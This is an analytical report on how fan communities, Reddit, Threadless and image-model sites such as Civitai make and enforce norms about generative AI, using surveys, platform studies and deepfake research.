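Authors who use AI can say so in AO3's free-text tags. The standard tag is "Created Using Generative AI", and there are narrower tags for AI text and AI images. Excluding the standard tag should also filter out works with the narrower ones.

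*AI and Fandom*, a call for academic papers written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, found 470 works on AO3 that mentioned AI tools and 20 on FanFiction.net. Two years later, AO3's main AI tag had more than 5,000 works, according to Minkel (2025) in *Where the Wild Stories Are*. That is at least a tenfold rise, while AO3 as a whole grew by less than half. In mid-December 2025, the narrower tag for AI-generated text had 2,901 works.

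These numbers are still small. In May 2025, about one AO3 work in 3,000 had the main tag. Even if the number of works with that tag has tripled since then, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand of the 17.88 million works that AO3's home page listed around the start of July 2026.

The tag's growth doesn't show how fast AI writing is spreading, because the count also rises when more authors disclose that they used AI. A few prolific accounts can inflate it too. On one page of AO3's December listing, a single account had posted 11 of the 20 works, all on the same day. They were French "villain songs" for characters such as Sailor Mars, made with a music generator, and none had more than three visits. This is close to the mass posting that the OTW said could count as spam, but the songs were accurately labeled, so a reader who had excluded the tag would not have seen them.

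The tag covers very different uses of AI. Minkel found that some writers had used AI for prose or pictures, and others for grammar checking or translation. Someone who excludes the tag to avoid machine-written stories will also miss a story that a person wrote in Russian and translated with ChatGPT.

Minkel thinks the tagged works are highly likely to be only a fraction of those made with AI. Authors who disclose using AI often sound defensive. Some promise to delete complaints, and one explained, "I'm not a writer."

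### Sites and events that chose differently

The Silmarillion Writers' Guild, the Tolkien archive that Dawn Felagund founded, faced the question in the same month as AO3. On May 5, 2023, a newcomer to its chat server mentioned making pictures with Bing's image generator, and a moderator asked whether the site needed a rule. The moderators first thought of labeling AI works so that people could avoid them, the usual approach in fandom. Within 41 minutes, they had decided not to welcome such works at all because the ethical problems were too serious.

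The moderators had two reasons for the ban. Dawn Felagund typed "feanor and silmarils" into an image generator and got a decent picture, which convinced her that making one took no skill. The moderators also thought that companies that trained models on fans' work had ignored two of fandom's strongest customs, asking permission and not making money. They showed members a draft of the ban on May 11, two days before the OTW's statement. Members made hundreds of comments, the moderators revised the draft twice, and the ban took effect on May 29. It covers anything made wholly or partly by prompting generative AI.

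AO3 is formally the more democratic of the two, since its members elect a board, while Dawn Felagund has the final say at the Guild. She attributes the difference in outcome to how easily people can leave. A small archive that ignored its members would lose them and close, whereas many writers will stay on AO3 whatever they think of its AI policy, because no other site has as many readers. Her account favors her own site, but the dates and the consultation are documented. She and Grundy also accept that AO3 couldn't copy the ban. The Guild's moderators don't make rules they can't enforce, and they doubt that anyone could police AI works fairly on a site that receives thousands of new works a day.

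Other sites have chosen rules between these two.

| What the site or event does about AI works | Example | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Allows them, with an optional label | AO3 | Readers can filter out works whose authors use the tag |
| Allows them, with a required label | Pixiv, a Japanese art site | Users can hide labeled works; artists can't use AI for paid commissions |
| Allows them if the uploader gives details | Inkbunny, an art site for furry fans | Uploaders name the model and the prompt |
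| Allows some AI tools with approval | Scribbles & Drabbles, an annual art and writing event | Moderators must approve the tool, and AI can't make the whole work |
| Allows them if a person reworks them | Danbooru, an image archive | AI-assisted pictures need "high-quality human retouching" |
| Bans them | SquidgeWorld, Toyhouse, Fur Affinity, the Silmarillion Writers' Guild | SquidgeWorld makes an exception for fragments quoted in essays |

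Fanlore's *AI Generated Content* describes the rules of Pixiv, Danbooru, SquidgeWorld and Toyhouse as of about 2025. Toyhouse, where artists keep profiles of their characters, has no written rule against AI images, but its staff remove those that users report. Fur Affinity, a large furry art site, banned AI images in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Fan events have moved towards bans faster than archives have. Dawn Felagund and Grundy checked the rules of 58 Tolkien fan events that had run since 2022 and found that 59 percent banned generative AI and none expressly allowed it. The earliest ban dated from October 2024. The share was 67 percent among events from the past year. The next most common ban, on bigoted works, appeared in the rules of 16 percent of the events.

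They take the absence of pro-AI events as a sign that few fans want them, but the evidence for that is weaker because they found events through a Tumblr blog, a list on Fanlore and the Guild's own chat server, and fans who like AI may gather elsewhere. Fans can also post AI stories on AO3 without organizing anything. Still, a change from almost no bans to a clear majority in about 18 months is fast. The oldest events, which began before fans moved to Tumblr in 2012, mostly have no AI rule. Their organizers may not have updated the rules, or may trust longtime participants not to submit generated work.

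Bans make the most sense in an exchange, where each participant writes a story at another's request and receives one in return. Someone who spends 20 hours on a gift has good reason to feel cheated if the story they get back took a minute. Cisternino and Radillo (2025), in *(Un)Creation*, extend this argument to all of fandom. Drawing on earlier work about the gift economy, they argue that much of a fanwork's worth lies in the labor that went into it, which a generator removes. They also reject the charge that fans are hypocrites because they borrow from authors too. They say fan fiction celebrates the original and doesn't compete with it, whereas AI companies build products that replace the people whose work they copied.

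Cisternino and Radillo's argument works best against a story generated from a one-line prompt. It is weaker against a writer who spends a month on a novel and adds one AI picture because she can't draw. They accept that she is still mainly creating something herself, but they would prefer that she ask or pay an artist, since that would keep the exchange between people. That preference is reasonable, but some writers can't find or afford an artist.

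### What the different rules have done

There is little evidence about the effects of these rules. DeviantArt, a large commercial art site, did the most to promote AI. In 2022 it launched its own image generator, DreamUp, and many users removed their art and closed their accounts, partly because the company had included everyone's work by default. From mid-2023, according to Fanlore, groups of linked accounts began selling large amounts of cheap AI art and character designs there. DeviantArt's staff didn't act against these accounts and in 2024 used them to advertise paid subscriptions. Artists on Toyhouse responded by compiling lists of sellers to block.

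AO3's decision did no such visible harm. Despite the threats of 2023, the site doubled its accounts over the next three years, and its April 2026 fundraising drive far exceeded its target. But a few hundred experienced writers could have left without anyone noticing among two million new readers a year.

Dawn Felagund reports a surge in membership and activity at the Silmarillion Writers' Guild over the past year or so. She wonders how much AI had to do with it, but nobody has measured its effect.

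National Novel Writing Month, a yearly challenge popular with fan writers though not strictly a fan fiction organization, may have influenced event rules more than either archive. In August 2024 it said that condemning AI categorically would ignore classist and ableist issues. Disabled and low-income writers were especially angry at being used as the justification. The organization announced its closure less than a year later, for several reasons. Dawn Felagund and Grundy suspect that the controversy prompted event organizers to write their first AI rules.

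### What 157 fans told researchers

*Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of fans' opinions. Its online questionnaire, open between May and July 2024, received 489 responses from adults who said they read or wrote fan fiction. Most turned out to be fake. Of the 489, 221 came from a single location and answered only the 44 required questions, at five or six seconds each. The researchers removed those and another 111 that followed the same pattern and came from email services that don't verify users. This left 157 people, 90 of whom wrote fan fiction.

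Of the 156 people who answered the main question, 43 percent opposed more use of AI in fan fiction, 26 percent were cautious but open-minded, 24 percent said it depended on how people used it, and only two people were excited. Of the 67 opponents, 56 were writers. About 62 percent of the writers in the survey were opposed, compared with about 16 percent of the people who only read. AO3's recent growth seems to consist largely of readers, so opposition may be weaker across the whole site than among the people who post there.

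Two-thirds of all respondents said they would be less interested in reading a story if they knew AI had generated it, and 6 percent said they would be more interested. Fifty-eight percent said they would feel deceived if they learned that AI had written a story they had already read, and 9 percent said they would be impressed.

Two-thirds also weren't sure they could recognize an AI story. Yet 58 percent said they had never read one, and 85 percent didn't believe AI could match the emotional depth of human writing. People who can't identify AI stories can't easily know either of those things. The survey is also more than two years old, and language models have improved a great deal since. Better models could change the minds of people who objected to quality, but they wouldn't resolve the objection that nobody had asked the original writers.

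Long-standing writers were the most resistant to AI. The researchers gave writers five statements about acceptable uses of AI, each allowing it a larger part in the writing than the last. Everyone broadly tolerated the smallest use. On each of the other four, writers with more than ten years in fandom were significantly less accepting than those with one to five years, and the gap was clearest for the largest use. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show whether opposition will fade as newcomers replace veterans or whether writers become more opposed the longer they stay.

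Writers' use of AI was less clear-cut than their beliefs about it. When asked which digital tools they used in their creative process, only 10 of the 90 mentioned AI-powered ones such as ChatGPT or the writing checker Grammarly. When shown a list of ten AI tools, 67 said they had used at least one. Grammarly was the most common, with 42 users, followed by ChatGPT with 35. The question didn't establish whether they had used the tools for fan fiction. The paper also reports that 30 writers had never used any AI tool, but both figures can't be right because they add up to 97, more than the 90 surveyed.

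Confusion over what counts as using AI means that a workable ban has to say which uses it covers. Among all respondents, 83 percent would read a story whose author had used AI only for spelling and grammar, so a rule against using AI "at all" would forbid something most fans accept.

The researchers recruited volunteers through fan mailing lists, Dreamwidth, convention chat servers, social media and word of mouth. Almost half of the respondents had been in fandom for more than ten years, and 63 percent lived in North America. Someone who reads on a phone and never talks to other fans was unlikely to see the invitation, and someone who posts AI stories without labels had little reason to accept it. The 43 percent figure therefore applies to committed English-speaking fans in 2024, and probably not to AO3's users as a whole.

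### When do people want to know?

Among the 157 fans, 86 percent thought that authors should be open about using AI, but this doesn't show how much use calls for a label. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 adults in the United States about this in August 2025, though the participants weren't fans in particular.

Each participant imagined one situation, as either the reader or the writer of a text, and answered yes or no when asked whether the writer should disclose the use of AI. The researchers varied four things about the writing: whether the writer could have managed without AI, how much effort she made, how closely she steered the AI, and how much of its text she copied directly. They also varied the text's purpose, which could be to entertain, to teach, or to let someone judge the writer, as a job application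 does.

Readers wanted disclosure more than writers did. The researchers report that writers had about 80 percent lower odds of thinking it necessary. For example, if 80 readers in 100 wanted a label in some situation, about 45 writers in 100 would.

That figure applies to one kind of case, in which the writer depended on AI, made little effort and barely steered it, but copied little of its text. According to the study's coefficients, the gap almost disappears if the writer steers the AI closely and nothing else changes, because readers are then much less concerned about a label while writers are, if anything, slightly more inclined to provide one. So readers and writers disagree most when the writer barely steers the AI, which is also when readers most want a label.

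Participants were also more likely to want disclosure when the writer had copied the AI's text directly or couldn't have produced the piece without it. The amount of effort made no significant difference, which fits poorly with the idea that a fanwork's worth lies in the labor behind it. The purpose of the text made no significant difference either, so people didn't appear to hold entertainment to a lower standard than a job application.

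Writers have nothing to lose by answering "yes" in a survey about an imagined situation, as they might in a real one. Fang and colleagues also point out that some may have answered "yes" to appear honest.

The results suggest that a plain label such as AO3's leaves out what readers care about most. Fang and colleagues and Alfassi and colleagues recommend that writers describe how they used AI, and some fans already do. One writer who posted a ChatGPT story about *Attack on Titan* for April Fool's Day listed the prompts and explained that the result combined three attempts. The writer had also asked for dialogue, since the first version had none, and corrected which character was the tea expert. A note like that shows readers how much was the writer's idea, but it takes longer to write than a tag, and readers can't check that it is true.

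### A label that nobody can check

AO3's volunteers can settle a dispute about a death warning by reading the story, but they can't settle one about an AI label that way, because the label describes how someone made the text, and a person and an AI could produce identical stories. AO3 could require every author to choose between "AI", "no AI" and "prefer not to say", much as it requires a choice about archive warnings. Cautious readers could then exclude stories marked "AI" or "prefer not to say", but volunteers would have no reliable way to correct an author who falsely chose "no AI".

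Bicchieri's distinction helps explain why this norm is forming slowly. Fans clearly have a normative expectation, since most of them believe that authors ought to disclose their use of AI. They have much less basis for an empirical expectation, which is the belief that authors actually do disclose it. A fan can see that other artists credit the designer of a costume, but she can't see how many unlabeled stories involved AI, so she can't tell whether others follow the rule.

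Authors who disclose their use of AI also face penalties. One respondent told Alfassi and colleagues that on finding an AO3 author who admits to generating stories, "I block them and hide all works by them". Research cited by Fang and colleagues shows that people think a text is worse and less trustworthy when it has an AI label. A writer who leaves off the label avoids both penalties, and two-thirds of the fans surveyed doubted that they would notice. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, finds that commercial producers have financial reasons to conceal AI use. The article concerns books, films and music on sale, but fans have an equivalent reason, since they get attention in return for their work.

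Minkel thinks loud hostility is probably pushing many people to hide their AI use, which fills some fandoms with works that readers can't filter out. Nobody has measured how many people do this, but the argument is convincing. It gives fans who want accurate labels a reason to treat people who label their AI use with some courtesy, even if they never read the stories.

One commenter on the OTW's statement said volunteers could easily check reported stories with software that claims to detect AI writing. Others replied that one such tool had labeled most of the US Constitution as AI-generated. Fang and colleagues consider detectors neither accurate nor reliable enough, especially as models and writers' habits keep changing.

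Even a fairly good AI detector would do harm on a site as large as AO3. Suppose AO3 had run one on the 2.6 million works users added in 2025, and it caught 90 percent of AI stories and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human ones. These rates are invented. The number of correct and wrong flags would depend on how many of the new works were AI stories, which nobody knows.

| Share of new works written by AI | AI works flagged | Human works wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
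|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 11,700 | 25,870 | 69 percent |
| 2 percent | 46,800 | 25,480 | 35 percent |
| 10 percent | 234,000 | 23,400 | 9 percent |

The number of false accusations stays at about 70 a day in every row, because most works are by people and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of those. That is about half as many cases as Policy & Abuse already receives, and each wrongly flagged author would need a hearing. If the detector scanned the whole archive at the same error rate, it would flag about 79,000 of the roughly 7.9 million works that were already on AO3 by August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

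Prolific writers would run the highest risk. If errors were random, someone with 100 stories would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag. But detectors react to style, so the errors probably wouldn't be random, and some writers would be accused repeatedly while others never were. Tushnet, who helped found the OTW, told Columbia News Service that detectors may misjudge translations and the work of people who aren't native English speakers.

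Accusers who rely on their own judgment have the same problem and don't know their error rate. Dawn Felagund thinks that false accusations would do more harm than the AI stories. The only fair test she can think of is to examine a document's editing history, which she does as a teacher but considers too invasive for fan fiction. She also repeats a remark from writers' forums that AI sounds like fans, rather than the other way around. If models did learn part of their style from fan fiction, some of the people accused of using AI wrote stories that the models learned from.

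Minkel thinks it is inappropriate to accuse a fan writer of using AI, because the accusation is only a guess and AO3 doesn't forbid AI. But that makes a norm against using AI hard to enforce. Fans punish plagiarism by posting the copied story next to the original, and they have no comparable evidence to post when they suspect someone of using ChatGPT.

### Comments from machines

Some of the accusations come from bots. In 2023, according to Fanlore, a bot left comments on thousands of AO3 works claiming that software had detected AI in them. Columbia News Service reports that since April 2024, writers have received waves of comments that show no knowledge of their stories. Many accuse the author of using AI, often to advertise an AI editor or a detection service.

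Rose Ding had just posted her first story after a year away when she received a comment that she was clearly "not passionate about the story anymore". She considered deleting her account. She then shared the comment on RedNote, a Chinese social network, and found that other writers had received the same one, which led her to suspect a bot. She still writes but is now more wary of readers she doesn't know.

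AI-generated comments do more damage than an AI story that nobody opens. Comments reward writers, and they are also how strangers become friends or start editing each other's drafts. Readers can filter out tagged AI stories, but comments are addressed to the author by name. After receiving several from machines, an author may doubt a sincere one from a shy reader who writes only a line of general praise.

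AO3 accepts AI fanworks but treats machine-written comments as spam. By the summer of 2025 it had lowered its limits on how often people could comment, particularly without an account, and added filters. Tushnet estimated that only one scam comment in a hundred still got through. Even so, roughly 12,000 of that year's complaints to Policy & Abuse concerned spam comments.

The limits also affected real people, including a user who said AO3 had blocked her from commenting on her own work. Allowing only logged-in users to comment stops many bots, but it also excludes readers who can't safely keep an account.

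## Do community-made rules work outside fandom, where people use AI tools?

Fans can't check one another's AI labels, but they share a long history and a fair idea of what other fans expect. Many people who use AI tools have neither. Can their communities still make rules that work? Fiesler first tried to answer an earlier version of this question in 2008.

YouTube's growth had alarmed copyright owners, who couldn't easily tell lawful remixes from infringing copies. In a law article that year, she pointed out that fans had made work from other people's characters for decades, mostly without conflict with the owners. Fans already shamed writers who plagiarized or sold their stories, much the same conduct the owners wanted to stop. She suggested that owners could let creators sort acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. She also saw no reason people who posted other kinds of amateur work couldn't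 develop norms as fans had.

Ten years later, after interviewing fans about credit and permission, Fiesler wrote that her research had supported many of the article's ideas, but that one, that other communities could do the same, was "completely wrong". She attributed the difference to fandom's long history and close ties, and to the secrecy that fans had valued for decades. Secrecy lowered their legal risk and kept their groups close enough to hold on to shared values.

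She still thinks copyright owners could learn from fans, and notes that documentary filmmakers have benefited from writing down their own understanding of fair use. But she doubts that other groups could copy fandom's success at policing itself. Most of her evidence came from fans, so her explanation of why other groups would fail needs to be tested on those groups.

### A T-shirt contest with its own police

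Threadless, a T-shirt company, runs a permanent design contest that looks like a poor place for norms. Anyone can submit a design under a made-up name. Other members score and comment on it, and the company prints a few of the best and pays the designers. Threadless counted 3.2 million participants in 2014, most of them strangers to one another, and the designers were competing for money.

Bauer, Franke and Tuertscher (2016), in *Intellectual Property Norms in Online Communities*, found seven well-established norms there. They searched members' discussions for phrases such as "rip off" and read 6,424 posts, including arguments about 155 alleged copies. Three norms would be familiar to a fan writer: don't copy a design, ask the designer before borrowing part of one, and credit her if you do. The other four are about enforcement. Members who suspect a copy should check whether it is one, tell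 everyone if they are right, give the accused a fair hearing, and join in the punishment, which is usually to give the design the lowest possible score and urge others to do the same.

Threadless treats accused designers more fairly than a Tumblr callout does because it gives them a hearing. Accusers have to link to the original, and members criticize people who accuse others before they are certain. An accused designer can defend herself by showing that the original artist gave permission.

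To test whether members acted on these norms, the researchers copied 64 recent designs over six months, with the company's consent, and submitted each copy under a false name four weeks after the original had appeared. Members exposed 30 of the copies, on average within 1.4 days. They caught 22 of the 32 copies whose originals had scored above the median, but only 8 of the other 32. They caught all three copies of designs that the company might plausibly have printed.

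Bauer and colleagues call the system remarkably effective and infer that few copies escaped notice beyond the 155 cases they found, but their own experiment suggests that many did. If members notice just under half of all copies, 155 visible cases imply about 330 in total. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers planted exact copies, which are the easiest to recognize. But most of the copies that went unnoticed came from designs that had attracted little interest, so members protected one another best where a thief stood to gain the most.

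Punishment seems to have changed many offenders' behavior. Only 7.1 percent copied again under the same name, and about 43 percent stayed at least as active as before. Another 23 percent stopped taking part, though some of them may have come back under new names.

These results fit poorly with Fiesler's explanation, because the people enforcing the norms were mostly not the victims or their friends. The original designers spotted only 5 of the 155 cases. In all, 111 members found at least one, and 14 found several. Members jokingly called such regulars the "Threadless police". Bauer and colleagues conclude that a large, loose community can enforce its norms without close ties if people can see breaches and punish them easily. Threadless keeps designs in a searchable archive, each with its own page for comments. It shows members' records on public profiles and lets a stranger punish a copier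 with one low score.

Threadless is only one company, and it had other advantages. It left most disputes to its members, who wanted an honest contest. Anyone could also settle an argument about copying by comparing the copy with the original, which a community that bans AI pictures usually can't do.

### What Reddit communities decided about AI

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write most of the rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected details of more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024, and used a language model to pick out rules about AI. Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared both times, the share with an AI rule rose from 0.6 to 1.2 percent. Among the largest 1 percent of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4 to 17.1 percent. The overall share is low partly because more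 than two-thirds of subreddits had no published rules.

The November 2024 collection contained 4,458 separate AI rules, and some fit more than one of these categories:

| What the rule does | Share of AI rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bans AI content outright | 55 percent | Nothing generated by AI |
| Bans it with exceptions | 24 percent | No AI fan art unless a person has heavily edited it |
| Allows certain uses | 19 percent | Members may post AI recipes if they make the salsa and photograph it |
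| Requires disclosure | 18 percent | The title must name the AI service |
| Requires AI | 1 percent | AI images only |

*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) gives two examples of groups that like AI. The subreddit r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated work, and r/aiArt forbids members to question whether someone made an image with AI. Community rules can therefore protect AI work from a question that other groups encourage people to ask.

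Reddit moderators who explain their AI rules mostly object to what members see, citing poor quality, low effort or inauthenticity. Only 3 percent of the rules mention ethics. The Silmarillion Writers' Guild, by contrast, based its AI ban partly on how companies had treated fans' work.

Celebrity groups make up 18 percent of the subreddits with AI rules, but only 4 percent of those that have rules but none on AI. In celebrity groups, 77 percent of the AI rules cover "fakes", mostly heavily edited photographs. One group bans fake pictures of the footballer Leah Williamson, whether someone edited them by hand or used AI. Such a rule may spare her some distress, but moderators of these groups usually explain their rules by saying that fakes are inauthentic or of poor quality.

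A subreddit without an AI rule may still have a norm about AI use. Lloyd and colleagues think moderators tend to write a rule after an incident has shown that members disagree, which might explain why support groups seldom have one. They also suspect that large groups with loose ties rely more on written rules than smaller ones, which can rely on custom.

Their data can't show whether members obey the rules. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) comes a little closer. It covers 57 art subreddits, 24 of which ban AI images. Claims that an image came from AI appeared on 0.21 percent of image posts in those 24 groups, and on 0.12 percent in the 33 groups whose rules don't mention AI. Figures this low could mean that people posted little AI art, or that few people admitted to it and few others noticed.

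After ChatGPT came out, several communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, banned AI answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) describes how their moderators combined detection software with their own judgment and could suspend or permanently ban offenders. This gives the bans force, but it also exposes honest writers to false accusations, the same problem that makes detectors a bad fit for AO3.

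The other method is to ask a crowd. Members of r/RealOrAI examine suspicious pictures and videos together and argue about whether AI made them. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, with the qualifier "for now". The members resemble the Threadless police, but they have to interpret clues, and better image generators leave fewer clues.

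AI text can also appear to follow a community's customs and still be inappropriate, as *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) found in subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. Moderators there have traditionally looked for posts that break the group's norms. The researchers suggest that moderators may now also have to examine replies that seem to follow those norms, because such replies can put people who ask for help at risk. For example, a reply could follow a custom of sharing personal experience by describing a recovery that never happened.

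Reddit can overrule its communities. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes an announcement to moderators that bans links to certain apps, and anything made with them, across the whole site. Otherwise, large social media companies have mostly extended their existing rules to cover AI content. Subreddits can therefore decide only the questions that Reddit leaves open.

### Models of real people on Civitai

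Civitai opened in 2022 as a site where people share image-generating models, including add-ons that tailor a model to a particular style, character or person. It had about 3 million members in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Its users had much of what supports norms elsewhere. They had usernames, discussed each other's work and could reward one another in a virtual currency.

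The company's policy stated that everyone has a right to their own likeness, and it banned pictures of real people in any mature or suggestive context. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that the ban covered pictures on the site, including those that advertised a model, but didn't clearly cover the model itself, even if its description hinted at what people would use it for.

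By December 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar number, 33,804 add-ons tagged as imitating a real person, or about 15 percent of its collection. It also notes that the company had no control over how people used a model once they had downloaded it.

In a closer study of Civitai and Hugging Face, Hawkins and colleagues identified 2,083 models of real people, 96 percent of which depicted women. They found no reference to the consent of anyone depicted. Some of the "celebrities" on Civitai were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

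Users could also offer payment for a model or picture they wanted. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 such requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found that 323 sought images of real people. At least 24 of those included example images that Civitai itself had rated as adult, so its staff could have used those ratings to find some of the requests most likely to break its rules.

Few people would have had to change their behavior to make a difference, since about 2,800 accounts had uploaded all the celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. But these users had little reason to fear for their reputations, unlike people in fandom, where a good reputation depends partly on keeping the rules. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who made abusive models and images on Civitai often became more prominent.

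Civitai did enforce some rules well. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, and the company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models intended for child sexual abuse material. Hugging Face has a stricter rule about adults, prohibiting content about people who haven't explicitly consented, and this seems to have had some effect. In the closer study, about 4 percent of the models from Hugging Face imitated a real person, compared with about 18 percent of those from Civitai. The researchers selected models differently on the two sites, so this comparison is rough. The 197 models they found on Hugging Face probably all broke its policy.

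In 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from card companies. Payment firms had more influence over the site than the thousands of women whose faces its users had copied. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites Civitai's move to cryptocurrency payments as an example of how sites adapt when mainstream payment firms withdraw. The ban could stop new downloads, but people could keep the copies they already had.

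### A forum that admits only celebrities

Some people who share sexual deepfakes have rules about whom they may depict. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a large forum for sexual material, which they don't name to avoid sending it visitors. Its section for fakes accepts only images of people who are at least 18 and meet one of several tests of fame. More than 12,000 people had posted about 104,000 times in that section, compared with 1,880 contributors and about 49,000 posts on MrDeepFakes, once the best-known site of this kind.

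The rule partly resembles the custom of leaving celebrities' families out of real person fiction. But nobody has published a count of how often members of this forum break it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and contributors but collected no images, so their data don't measure this. Rules that depend on fame are also easy to stretch, as the little-known Instagram user with a "celebrity" model on Civitai suggests.

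The forum would still cause harm if every member obeyed the rule. Children and private people would be protected, which matters a great deal, but the famous women would still not have agreed to anything. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro consider the vast majority of what the rule allows to be non-consensual. Members agreed on whom they may target without giving any of the targets a say, which is the danger to outsiders that Ellickson warned about.

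### Stories for one reader

Members of all these communities can at least see what others post, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied fiction that may never have had an audience. It used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models from a free website whose users agreed to the release. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024. A language model sorted the 573,453 conversations in English. About 34 percent included a request for fiction, and 49 percent of those, or 95,450 conversations, involved fan fiction.

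These figures describe conversations, not people. Two percent of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80 percent of it. Counting only one conversation per user lowers the share of fiction from 34 to 7.1 percent. The collection covers only about 10,000 users, and because the site was free and required no account, it may have attracted people who wanted to test what the models would write.

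Even so, the 10,000 or so people on this one website had 95,450 fan fiction conversations in just over a year, while AO3's main AI tag had a little over 5,000 works in May 2025. A conversation isn't a finished story, and many were repeated attempts at the same one. Some users asked for versions of one plot for months, apparently because they enjoyed the variations. But if these habits are at all typical, fans are arguing about a small part of the AI stories that people generate.

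A norm has little effect on this kind of writing. Someone alone with a chatbot can't see what other users do, and nobody whose opinion she values is watching, so she has little basis for either of the expectations that Bicchieri describes. Some users may have shared their stories with friends or on fan sites, where customs would apply again, but Gupta and colleagues don't know whether any did.

In April 2025 a fan fiction writer complained on Reddit that a devoted reader of her long serial had been putting each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one during the two-week wait. The writer called this "insulting and violating". Fandom's older customs don't clearly settle who was right. Fans expect people to ask before publishing a sequel, but not before imagining one. This reader didn't publish anything, but did give the chapters to an AI company without asking the writer.

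Character.AI users write characters for other users to chat with. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, examined 2.1 million characters and cautiously estimated that about one in four came from a specific fandom. Users can see a character's opening message and object to it, but they can't see each other's chats. In November 2025, the company banned minors from open-ended chat because of safety concerns, a rule that users could not have enforced on one another.

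### Which conditions carry over

Ostrom, whose work Fiesler draws on, studied how people manage shared resources without either a government or private owners running them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared mountain pastures, forests and irrigation systems that villagers had shared for generations with others that had failed. She found eight features in the lasting ones:

- clear limits on who may use the resource
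- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that start small
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities that let the group govern itself
- several layers of organization in larger systems

Fandom has versions of several of these. Fans send a private message before a callout, and AO3's volunteers ask an author to fix a problem before they suspend her. Threadless has monitors who are members themselves and a quick public hearing. Reddit has site-wide rules above those of each subreddit.

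The table below adapts Ostrom's ideas to the cases in this report. The entries are judgments from the evidence above and not measurements.

| Condition | Fandom | Reddit | Image-model sites | Private chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact | Present in small fandoms | Present in small groups | Present among regular users | Absent |
| Reputation to lose | Present for writers, weak for silent readers | Partly present | Present, but breaking rules can improve it | Absent |
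| Shared stake in the rules | Present | Present where AI posts crowd out what members came for | Absent until payment firms applied pressure | Absent |
| Cheap compliance | Present for credit, absent for AI labels that attract hostility | Present for labels where AI is welcome | Absent for users who want models of real people | Absent, since obeying can mean going without the story |
| Visible breaches | Present for copying, mostly absent for AI | Mostly absent for AI | Present on the site, absent after download | Absent |
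| Host on the community's side | Present on AO3 | Mostly present | Partly present | Absent, since the company makes the rules |
| Voice for people depicted | Absent, except where streamers publish boundaries | Absent | Weak, through requests for removal | Absent |

Threadless managed without close ties between members partly because breaches of its rules were easy to see. On Civitai, visibility alone achieved little, because most users had no reason to object to the celebrity models, which anyone could find by their tag.

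The difference lies in what members stand to lose. A villager who grazes too many cows leaves less grass for his neighbors, so they have a reason to stop him. Ostrom's comparison needs care here because copying a story or downloading a model doesn't use it up. Copying still damages members' trust in the contest on Threadless, and in fandom it can discourage writers whose stories other fans want to read. On Civitai, one more model of an actress did no harm to other users until payment firms became involved, and then it threatened services that all of them used.

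All four settings also fall short on Ostrom's principle about having a say. The villagers who made rules for a pasture were largely the people who suffered when the rules failed, but people who make pictures of an actress can satisfy every other condition in the table while she has no part in the decision. Fandom does little better, since the fourth wall forbids fans from asking her. Civitai let people request the removal of their likeness, but they first had to discover that a model of them existed.

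### Two laws and what they leave to custom

US law gives people shown in sexual images some of the power that these communities don't give them. The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes publishing sexual deepfakes a crime and requires sites to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Sites had a year to set up a procedure, so the removal requirement has applied since May 2026. A woman who finds a deepfake of herself can request its removal without having to persuade the forum's members. But she has to find it first, and the Act covers images and videos, not the models that produce them.

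Early evidence about the Act's influence is discouraging. The House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, 2025, after the president had said he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each forum, they estimated how many deepfakes people would have posted if neither event had happened, using activity in the sections for other kinds of pornography.

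Deepfake activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three forums. On one, posting had begun to rise before either event, so the events can't explain the whole increase there. The researchers found no sign that any of the forums were taking deepfakes down, and they conclude that people mostly moved their activity elsewhere. Fan writers did much the same when LiveJournal and Tumblr turned against them. Being able to leave a hostile host protects a community's customs, including harmful ones.

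The study looked at the effects of the threat of a law and the loss of one large site. It ended more than seven months before sites had to start removing images on request, so it can't show whether that requirement works.

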